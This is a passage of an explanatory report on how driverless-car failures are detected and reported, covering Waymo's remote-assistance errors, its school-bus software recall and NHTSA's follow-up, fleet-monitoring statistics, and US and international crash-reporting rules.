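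The car's caution had worked, but the human's answer undid it. Companies say that their software rejects unsafe advice, and Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. That protection works when the car has its own good evidence against the advice, but in Austin the question was about exactly what the software was unsure of.

Suppose that the software puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability falls to

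(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98), or about 16%.

A 16% chance that the bus's signals are active should be more than enough to keep the car still, because waiting needlessly delays some traffic, while passing a loading bus can kill a child. A car that acted on the more likely possibility would drive on. Waymo could also require two agents to agree before a car moves. If their errors were independent, this would cut the rate of wrong permissions from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2,500. But both agents would be looking at the same video, so they might well make the same mistake.

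The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No". The senator's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's practice of accepting foreign licences for its overseas staff is an unlikely explanation. A fraction of a second's delay also seems unlikely to explain the answer, since the car had been standing there while four vehicles went past. Another possibility is that agents answer too quickly. Waymo judges them on handling time as well as correctness, and its cars send questions even when the software could proceed with high confidence. An agent who mostly confirms the software's correct decisions may start to answer out of habit.

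### After the collision in Santa Monica

Eleven days later, on 23 January, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two vehicles. The Waymo car, travelling at 27 km/h (17 mph), braked but still struck her, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

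A remote assistant could hardly have helped before the impact, because the event was over faster than anyone could read a question. Waymo designs its collision alerts to reach remote staff in about 100 milliseconds. After the collision, an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

The Waymo car in Santa Monica stopped in its lane almost immediately and moved only later, with help from a person. In the 2023 Cruise crash, by contrast, the car pulled over by itself and dragged a pedestrian. But Waymo told the senator that its software is meant to pull over after a collision whether or not staff confirm it, so the human check in Santa Monica may not be required. NHTSA (2026) is investigating both the car's behaviour before the impact and Waymo's response after it.

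### When every car needs help at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes also asked remote staff for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". According to the company, a backlog built up, and delayed answers added to the congestion in some cases.

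More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to a summary of a city hearing by the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say how long the cars had blocked traffic, so the length of the backlog is unknown.

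A small pool of agents works well as long as cars need help at different times. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so they can handle 140 requests a minute. If cars independently send an average of 70 a minute, chance alone will rarely push the number above about 95, and almost no car waits. If a power cut raises the average to 210, the backlog grows by 70 every minute. After ten minutes, 700 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach an agent. The waiting cars may also block others, which then need help too.

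Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from that day. Clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each request separately. The outage also hit mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have been unable to reach an agent, though Waymo blames the backlog.

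Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will offer fewer cars if necessary. Such a limit has to take effect before the queue forms, because stopping hundreds of cars afterwards can block the same streets.

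Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests in the next outage, but it also means that people will check fewer of those crossings, so the software will have to get more of them right without a human check.

### Reviewing the logs

An engineer can replay a failure slowly, compare it with thousands of other trips and see what the software had recorded at each moment. In Tempe, the software discarded tracking history by design, so this must have affected other drives too. A search of old logs for objects whose classification kept changing might have exposed the problem on a trip where nobody was in danger.

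Uber's safety drivers could use a tablet to mark moments when the software behaved oddly, which helped engineers decide what to search for. Driverless cars have no safety driver to do this, so their engineers depend more on automatic flags, remote sessions and outside complaints.

Waymo records every interaction between an agent and a car and audits a sample of them, and Tesla audits selected sessions every week. Random samples are slow to reveal rare mistakes. If reviewers check one session in a hundred and agents make a certain mistake twice a day, the first example will take 50 days on average to appear in the sample. If the mistake involved school buses, reviewers could find it within a day by checking every session with a question about one, but only if they already suspected that school buses were a problem.

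The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025 and confirmed that its practices followed industry guidance. Following that guidance does not show how often agents give wrong answers, and the Austin incident happened after the audit.

### Which delays people can shorten

A safety driver can cut the time between a failure and a safe response to a second or two, even when the software has not detected the failure. This makes safety drivers valuable in testing, provided that something else monitors their attention and the car warns them early enough to act.

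Remote assistants mainly shorten the delay after the machine has detected a problem, such as the wait at a confusing junction or the time before an ambulance is called. A wrong answer from an assistant can lead the machine to dismiss a problem it had detected. Log review comes too late to help on the trip when a failure happened, but it can shorten the days or months a company takes to recognise a pattern. During that time, every other car with the same software may repeat the failure.

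## How long can a software fault run across a whole fleet?

All the cars in a driverless fleet run much the same software, so one update can give every car the same fault within weeks. In one well-documented case, Waymo got a fix for a school bus fault onto every car 89 days after releasing the faulty software. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

### What the August update changed

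Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign that folds out from the side, is extended. Waymo had also programmed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The new software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

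As in the Cruise crash, no part had failed, so heartbeats and self-tests would not have caught this fault, but a rule that the car must stay still until the bus's stop arm folds back would have. The fix has a similar effect, since the software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying still for the bus.

| Date | What happened | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo begins to release the new software | 0 |
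| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly | about 26 |
| 22 September | A car slows to 8 km/h (5 mph) for a school bus and then drives on, the first known event | 33 |
| October | Engineers find the cause | 42 to 72 |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release | 71 |
| 5 November | The first cars receive the fix | 77 |
| 17 November | Every car has the fix | 89 |
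| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 104 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report | 112 |

The 89 days consist of 33 days before the first known event, 38 days from that event to the decision to send out a fix, and 18 days to install the fix on every car. All 3,067 cars had the new software by the time of the recall, so the recall led to no further changes to the cars.

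The 33 days run from the release to the first known event on 22 September, so they don't measure how long detection took. Waymo says its field monitoring found the event but doesn't say when anyone looked at it, and the company only later worked out that it was the first. Waymo recognised the pattern in October, between 42 and 72 days after the release. Few cars may have had the software before mid-September, in which case the first known event came only about a week after broad deployment.

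In October 2025, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the distance driven by Waymo's fleet at about two million miles a week. If the fleet kept that pace and the fix rolled out steadily, it drove roughly 16 million miles (26 million km) on the faulty software after mid-September. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

### Who noticed, and how

Waymo had the most data. Its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out. Waymo was also receiving citations by then. It links 12 of them to the fault, the earliest for an event on 25 September.

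NHTSA's investigation started from a single video. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that an Atlanta television station aired it in September. A Waymo car leaving a side street stopped at a school bus, then drove around its front and down its left side while students were getting off on the right. The incident happened on 22 September, the same day as Waymo's first known event. They may be the same event, but Waymo says the car slowed to 5 mph, while NHTSA says it stopped first.

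NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, 25 days after the event in the video. Its file listed one incident, but the agency judged that earlier ones were likely, given how many miles Waymo was driving.

The Austin school district already had the evidence. All 519 of its buses carried cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the district mailed each ticket to Waymo as the car's owner. But the bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, and the district reviewed its footage only when news from Atlanta prompted it to, a district police official explains in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district had mailed more than 6,700 tickets since August, so a handful to one owner would have been easy to overlook.

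By 29 October, the cameras had recorded 12 cases. That day the district wrote to Waymo, asking it to pay $2,100 in unpaid fines and act immediately, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo decided on its fix the next day. The letter probably had little influence on that decision, because the engineers had already found the cause and developed a change.

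The count reached 19 by 20 November. In a letter that day, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD complained that five of the cases came after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

But the roll-out only began on 5 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the latest of the 19 cases to 14 November, three days before the last cars received the fix. All five cars may therefore still have had the old software. This makes the cases weak evidence that the fix failed, but they suggest that Waymo's assurance was premature.

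The regulator had less current information than the company or the schools. On 24 November, a week after the roll-out ended, the head of NHTSA's defects office was still asking by email whether Waymo had developed a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

### Cases that the update may not explain

Austin alone had 19 cases by 14 November, so at least seven are not among the 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault. Some may have happened before 25 September, because the district's count starts with the school year on 19 August. Others may have a different cause. The recalled fault makes a car start moving again too soon after stopping or slowing for a bus, but NewsNation describes videos in which cars did not stop for the bus at all, or passed the first of its two stop arms and then stopped abruptly beside it.

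The Atlanta video also doesn't quite match the fault described in the recall report. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, which would be a problem with what the car could detect. In the recall report, the software determines that the car should wait but then lets it proceed.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's public schools had recorded nine passings by Waymo cars since May 2025, three months before the faulty release of 20 August. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with that release, so if any of the nine happened earlier, it must have had another cause.

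The count alone doesn't show that any of them did. "Since May" may just be the period the district searched, and MotorBiscuit reports that Waymo's robotaxis began operating in Atlanta over the summer. The dates of the nine cases would show whether any did.

Waymo reported "increased rates," which suggests that its cars were already passing some school buses before the update. If so, removing the effect of the update would return the rate to its earlier level, but not to zero.

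### Did the fix work?

Waymo said in December that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In early December, Austin's school district lent the company seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. The NTSB lists another on 14 January. The 12 January violation followed the remote assistant's wrong answer, which the recalled software did not cause.

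In December, the Atlanta schools' count of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses was six, according to Spotlight South Cobb News' *NHTSA Investigating Waymo After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses in Atlanta*. By late January, it had risen to nine, but the three extra cases may be new or may have come from older footage. The district had already told its bus drivers to make sure that a Waymo car had stopped completely before they opened their doors, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025).

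On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 Waymo cars. NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The agency keeps the total confidential.

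The fact that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the period after it was much longer. There were roughly 60 school days between the August release and the fix on 17 November 2025, and about 170 between the fix and the opening of the query. If the cars had kept passing buses at the same rate per school day, 74% of the incidents would have come after the fix (170 / 230). If the fix had halved the rate, the share would still have been 59% (85 / 145).

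On these figures, if most of the violations came after the fix, they were still occurring at 35% or more of the earlier rate (60 / 170). The real rate could have been lower, because the fleet was growing and more people were watching for violations. NHTSA's statement is therefore evidence that the problem continued, but it doesn't establish that the fix made no difference.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* reports that Waymo also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and that it welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

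If the citations stopped only in March, Waymo's cars were still passing buses illegally well after the November fix, and a later change may have caused any improvement. Citations are also an incomplete measure. In December 2025, AJC (2025) reported that Atlanta's courts could not process ordinary traffic citations for autonomous vehicles, so an officer who saw a violation had to write a report instead, although the city did mail notices with $1,000 fines for passing school buses. Months without a citation would be better evidence in Austin, where every bus has cameras, but how much better depends on how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

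NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate or what caused the later incidents. The priority-vehicle fault may remain in some situations, or it may be gone and cars may be passing buses for other reasons, such as a hidden stop arm or bad advice from a remote assistant. In the second case, the fix would have corrected the defect Waymo described, but children getting off a bus would still have been at risk. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency aims to find the causes behind the "post-remedy reports". The query could lead NHTSA to ask for a new or wider recall.

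### Weaknesses that wait for the right conditions

The school bus fault has a known start date because an update introduced it. Waymo has not tied the weaknesses behind two of its other recalls, both from 2026, to any update.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 64 km/h (40 mph) speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads. That same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places with a high risk of such floods, and four days later it decided on a recall. A permanent fix was still in development on 11 May, when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

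The other recall covers cars that drove into closed freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp. A safety committee began to review the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars identified closures and responded to them. According to EVwire, the restriction applied only in Phoenix.

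On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo suspended freeway driving the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall, after at least 13 events.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production dates of recalled systems | August to November 2025 | March 2022 to April 2026 | March 2022 to May 2026 |
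| First reported event | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| First restriction on driving | None listed | Same day | 9 days later at the earliest |
| Recall decision | 71 days later | 4 days later | 58 days later |
| Software fix on every car | 56 days later | In development on 11 May | 79 days later |

The flood case had the fastest response, measured from the first reported event. But the recalled systems go back more than four years, so the weakness may have been present for much of that time, though its true age is unknown. A system's production date doesn't establish when it could first have failed. For example, some of the recalled systems date from 2022, but Waymo began offering freeway rides only in November 2025, according to EVwire, so its robotaxi service had about five months of exposure to freeway construction zones before the first reported event.

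How long such a weakness stays hidden depends mostly on how much the fleet drives in the conditions that expose it. Suppose a car encounters a certain kind of flood once every ten million miles on average. A fleet that drives two million miles a week will take about five weeks to encounter the first case, while a fleet a tenth of that size will take almost a year. As a company adds cars and cities, it should therefore expect to find old weaknesses even if its software never gets worse.

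When an update introduces a fault, engineers can compare failure rates before and after the release, and a method such as CUSUM can detect the change. An old weakness surfaces without any change to the software, when the fleet encounters a storm, a new road layout or a new city. Engineers therefore have to imagine the situation in advance, test for it, or wait for the first failure.

Some faults belong to both kinds. The August update introduced the school bus fault, but it could appear only when a car met a stopped school bus. If Waymo had released the same software at the start of the summer holidays, the fault might have stayed hidden until the new school year.

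Identical software also makes cars fail in groups. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day, and seven did in the Bay Area on another. In such cases, a detection delay of minutes can matter as much as one of weeks. If the cars arrived one after another, a warning from the first could have kept the rest out, but Waymo's report doesn't give the times.

### What fleet monitoring adds

Fleet monitoring works more slowly than a car's own monitors, but it combines evidence from all the cars.

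Field monitoring often begins with an event trigger, a rule that marks part of a recording for review. For school buses, the rule might be that the car passed a bus while its stop arm was out. Waymo's field monitoring found the 22 September event even though it led to no citation. Waymo has not described the rule it used. If that rule relies on the car's perception, it will miss any event in which the car didn't detect the stop arm. The cameras on Austin's buses record a passing car regardless of what its software detected.

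After engineers recognise one failure, they can search the logs for similar ones. In its October analysis, for example, Waymo linked separate events to a single cause and identified the earliest known one.

A rise in the rate of an event can take weeks to distinguish from chance. Suppose a fleet normally has two events of some type in a week, and an update raises that to six. Even without a fault, the fleet would have six or more in about one week out of 60, so a company that tracks 300 types of event with the same normal rate will see about five of them reach six every week when nothing is wrong. If analysts wait for 12 events in two weeks, they will get only about one false alarm every seven weeks, but the faulty software will have run for another week.

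A staged release limits how many cars have a new fault while engineers look for it. Waymo began releasing the August software on the 20th and deployed it broadly only in mid-September. Staging works best for common failures. If a fleet met 4,000 stopped school buses a week and a new fault made cars pass one in every thousand, the whole fleet would pass about four a week, and the few cars in an early stage might pass none.

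| Share of fleet with the update | Buses met per week | Expected failures per week | Chance of at least one failure in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 25% | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100% | 4,000 | 4 | 98% |

If the company updated only 5% of the fleet at first, it would wait five weeks on average for the first failure, and it would still have to notice that failure. It could improve its chances of catching the fault early by sending the updated cars where they will meet many school buses. It could also test the new software on recordings of past encounters before installing it in any car, although a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different decision.

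Staging also delays repairs. Waymo took 12 days to roll out the school bus fix, and the last five of Austin's 19 cases happened during that time. A faster roll-out would have removed the known fault sooner but could have spread any mistake in the fix to the whole fleet. Waymo could have reduced the risk from the delay by updating the cars in Austin and Atlanta first, but whether it did is not public.

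A company can also return to the previous version of its software (a rollback). None of the three recall reports describes one. Waymo kept the August release and corrected the school bus fault in it, although the company says the earlier software did not have the fault. A rollback might have been faster, but it would also have removed any improvements in the August release.

The nearest documented equivalent is Waymo's freeway suspension, which restricted where its cars could drive without changing their software. Waymo stopped freeway driving on 19 May 2026, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. Its cars kept driving on ordinary streets throughout. A restriction like this can take effect within a day, before anyone knows the cause of the fault, and it works even if every earlier version of the software has the same weakness.

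Taking the cars off the road is harder when the danger is part of everyday traffic. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, which is more than eight hours a day and covers most of both rush hours. Waymo refused because it disagreed with the district's view of the risk.

Outsiders can't tell how many of these faults Waymo detects through its own monitoring and how many it learns of from complaints. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how Waymo first learned of each school bus incident, how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and whether Waymo had withdrawn earlier versions of the software. With answers to the first two questions, outsiders could estimate the share of failures Waymo finds itself and the failure rate. NHTSA asked similar questions in a separate inquiry into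 how the cars behave near schools, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

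## Which failures must be reported, and which never appear in the data?

NHTSA had to ask Waymo about its school bus incidents because the agency's crash reporting rule does not cover a car that passes a bus without hitting anything. Most reporting rules for automated machines are also triggered by harm or damage. A failure that causes neither usually reaches a regulator only if somebody complains, films it or issues a ticket.

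### The US crash reporting order

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. Only the companies that NHTSA names in the order must report, not car owners. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* puts the number of companies at 106. The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road.

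The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's own car counts as involved even if it touched nothing, as long as somebody alleges that its braking, steering or other behaviour contributed to another vehicle's impact.

A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. A company therefore can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the software handed back control just before the impact. An attempt to switch the system on within that window also counts, even if the car rejected it.

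| Deadline | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five calendar days after the company has notice | A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, a tow-away, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, except tow-aways |
| 15th of the month after the company has notice | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, or with less damage if the car was the only vehicle or struck another vehicle or object | No report |

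Before June 2025, companies had one day to report crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user. NHTSA says this deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while its own follow-up often began several days later. It also says most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. That is somewhat reassuring, but it leaves companies to decide which crashes are noteworthy and what to say about them. For example, Cruise met NHTSA the day after its 2023 crash and did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

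The order also needs clearance from the White House budget office, because nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number. The previous clearance was granted in March 2023 for three years. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA asked for another three years, left the order unchanged and said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation. Reports continued in the meantime, including one from Tesla on a fatal crash in May 2026.

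### What enters the data, and when

Small differences between events decide whether the order applies.

| Event | Does the order require a report? | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless car knocks down a cyclist, who goes to hospital | Yes | 5 days after notice |
| A driverless car scrapes a parked car, causing $400 of damage | Yes | 15 to 45 days after notice |
| Another driver scrapes a stationary driverless car, causing $400 of damage | No | |
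| A car on Level 2 assistance scrapes a parked car, causing $5,000 of damage | No | |
| A driverless car passes a school bus that is loading children | No | |
| A stalled driverless car blocks an ambulance | No | |
| A van swerves round the stalled car and hits a lamp post, causing $3,000 of damage | Yes, if somebody alleges that the stalled car contributed | 15 to 45 days after notice |

The range of 15 to 45 days comes from the monthly deadline. A company that learns of a scrape on 31 January has until 15 February, and one that learns of it on 1 July has until 15 August.

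The Santa Monica collision in January 2026 fell under the five-day reporting track, even though the child walked away, because any impact with a pedestrian qualifies. The school bus violations did not qualify for either track. Manufacturers must separately report safety defects, but only after they determine that a defect exists. Waymo filed its recall report 112 days after it released the faulty software.

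The order would not have required a crash report for the stalled Waymo cars or the delayed ambulance in the San Francisco power cut. Yet Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the Department of Transportation's warning that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public". *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* (Stillman) reports that Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, planned to meet developers about the problem. But NHTSA has declined to make companies report near misses, saying this would add to their burden. In June 2026 it also withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

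Regulators therefore rely heavily on complaints. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began to review a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The file covers an estimated 1,000 cars and lists no crashes. The evidence is one complaint and three videos from social media. Tesla's logs should contain each car's speed in every school zone, but the order does not require Tesla to report this data.

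### When does a company have notice?

Both deadlines run from the day the company has notice of the crash, not from the day of the crash. Notice includes information from any source and in any form, such as vehicle data, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news report. The company has to report even if it has not verified the facts, but it does not have to look for crashes.

A driverless taxi sends data to its operator all the time. But according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, some privately owned cars with Level 2 assistance can transmit very little, so the manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner gets in touch, and the owner may not mention that the system was on.

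Two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free driver assistance system, show how long a manufacturer can take to learn of a crash. Ford learned of one, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of the other, in Philadelphia, after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company. Under the present rule, Ford could report a crash like the Philadelphia one five weeks after it happened and still be on time.

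A company that collects more data will also appear to have more crashes. By December 2024, Tesla had reported over 1,500 crashes and accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal ones, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. Smith, the law professor who wrote about the Cruise investigation, noted that Tesla had more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and received more crash data from them in real time. We therefore can't tell from those totals whether a system is dangerous or well monitored.

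### The case for more reporting, and for less

The account of the Ford crashes comes from a submission by Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, which argues that the definition of notice rewards companies for not looking for crashes. Ford already collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed its data collection programmes to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants companies that are technically able to monitor their vehicles to have a duty to find and report crashes.

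NHTSA answered critics of the definition by saying that notice covers information from any source, not only from the vehicle. That doesn't help when the company has received no information at all. Requiring manufacturers to look for crashes would cost more for those whose cars cannot yet send crash data, but NHTSA could begin with manufacturers that already collect data for their own purposes.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the car industry's main US trade group, says NHTSA underestimates the work of crash reporting because companies have to review every crash they hear about, including the many that turn out not to be reportable. Under an older reporting rule, manufacturers sent NHTSA about 18,000 claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022. Level 2 steering assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025, so the number of crashes to check will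 grow.

The cost still looks modest. NHTSA estimates 19,208 hours of work a year for all companies together, or about $2.4 million. If staff also spent two hours on each of 18,000 claims, at NHTSA's average labour cost of $126 an hour, that would add $4.5 million, or 29 cents for each of the 15.7 million vehicles sold in the US for model year 2025.

The alliance argues more convincingly that as driver assistance becomes common, more crashes will happen while it is on, whether or not it played any part. Without the number of vehicles or the miles they drove, a rising count may only reflect rising use. But this is at least as good a reason to collect mileage as to stop collecting crash reports. NHTSA refused to do either. It describes the order as an early warning system and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

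The alliance would drop Level 2 systems from the order and rely on other sources, such as owners' complaints and the older reporting rule. NHTSA has a strong counterargument: reports under the older rule arrive only quarterly, do not identify vehicles with driver assistance, and cover a death only if somebody has already made a claim or alleged a defect.

The two sides also disagree about the 30-second window. The alliance proposes five seconds, citing a clause in UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car covers 900 metres in 30 seconds and 150 metres in five. NHTSA kept the longer window to allow for the handover between system and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the system is in control. The longer window includes some crashes unrelated to the system, but investigators can set those aside later. They may never learn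 of a crash that falls outside a five-second window.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance with the order. The agency had found numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them. It submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025; Claims Journal, 2025).

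In a letter of 25 September, NHTSA (2025) lists 123 reports with potential delays and asks Tesla about outages in its databases, interruptions in the flow of data from its cars, and communication faults in modules on the vehicles. If Tesla's explanation is right, the channel meant to reveal failures had itself failed, and nobody had noticed for months. If the data never reached Tesla, the company may have had no notice, and the reports could be months old without being legally late.

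In the September letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla to list every reportable crash it knew of from customers' claims but had not reported. NHTSA (2025) left out that request in a revised letter dated 10 October. It instead asked how Tesla handles complaints that its own data does not corroborate, and why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which *The Independent* had covered in September. A news article can count as notice, so missing vehicle data would not by itself excuse a failure to report such a crash.

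Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. The inquiry was still open in late April 2026, according to *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (Money Talks News, 2026), and *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (OhMyGeek!, 2026) described it as continuing in September. More than a year after the inquiry began, NHTSA had announced no finding or penalty. The maximum penalty for a violation is $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

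### What the public version leaves out

A company may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still receives all three but withholds them from the public while its chief counsel decides whether the claim is justified.

Three Tesla crashes illustrate the effect. On 6 October 2025, a Model 3 came to rest in a lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, where a truck hit it from behind. On 31 October, another stopped on a highway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup ran into it. In May 2026, a third left the road in Clute, Texas, after reaching 167 km/h (104 mph). In each crash the driver died, and Tesla reported that driver assistance had been verifiably engaged.

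According to OhMyGeek!, Tesla withheld all three confidential fields in each report. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the cars were running Autopilot or Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving software, or why two cars stopped on a highway. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a failure that could recur in many other cars, or the driver may have fallen ill or gone to sleep. In November, when three more deaths came to light in the redacted federal records, Hill and Parkinson (2026) raised the same problem in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

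Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA requires companies to mark only the specific words that need protection, and says it will keep reviewing what it can release. A company may have a fair claim to protect a description of how its software works, but it is harder to justify treating the position of the vehicles or the order of events as a trade secret.

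The public files also give dates only by month, so readers can see that a report arrived half a year late but not whether a company met a five-day deadline. Even the exact date of the crash would not settle this, because the deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash.

### California, the UK, Europe and the UN

Other systems of regulation pay more attention to failures without a crash, though several of their strongest provisions are not yet in force.

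| Rules | Failures without a crash | Monitoring in service | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order | Not covered | None beyond crash reports | No requirement to record |
| California's rules, as they stood in 2025 | Yearly report of disengagements, for test cars | Collision reports within 10 days, for test cars | Sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Traffic infractions | Government must monitor performance and report every year | Approved companies can be required to collect and share data |
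| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | Manufacturer must monitor safety in use | Reports to the authorities that approve vehicles | Log of events in the driving system |
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping | Car logs severe failures and emergency manoeuvres | Manufacturer's safety management must cover cars in use | Log with the time of each event |

A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over for safety reasons or the software gives up control. Disengagement counts include failures that cause no harm, but they depend on how cautious the drivers are, and a driverless taxi has no test driver to take over. In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports on system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. Under that proposal, the state's data would include a car that stalled in front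 of an ambulance, even if there was no collision.

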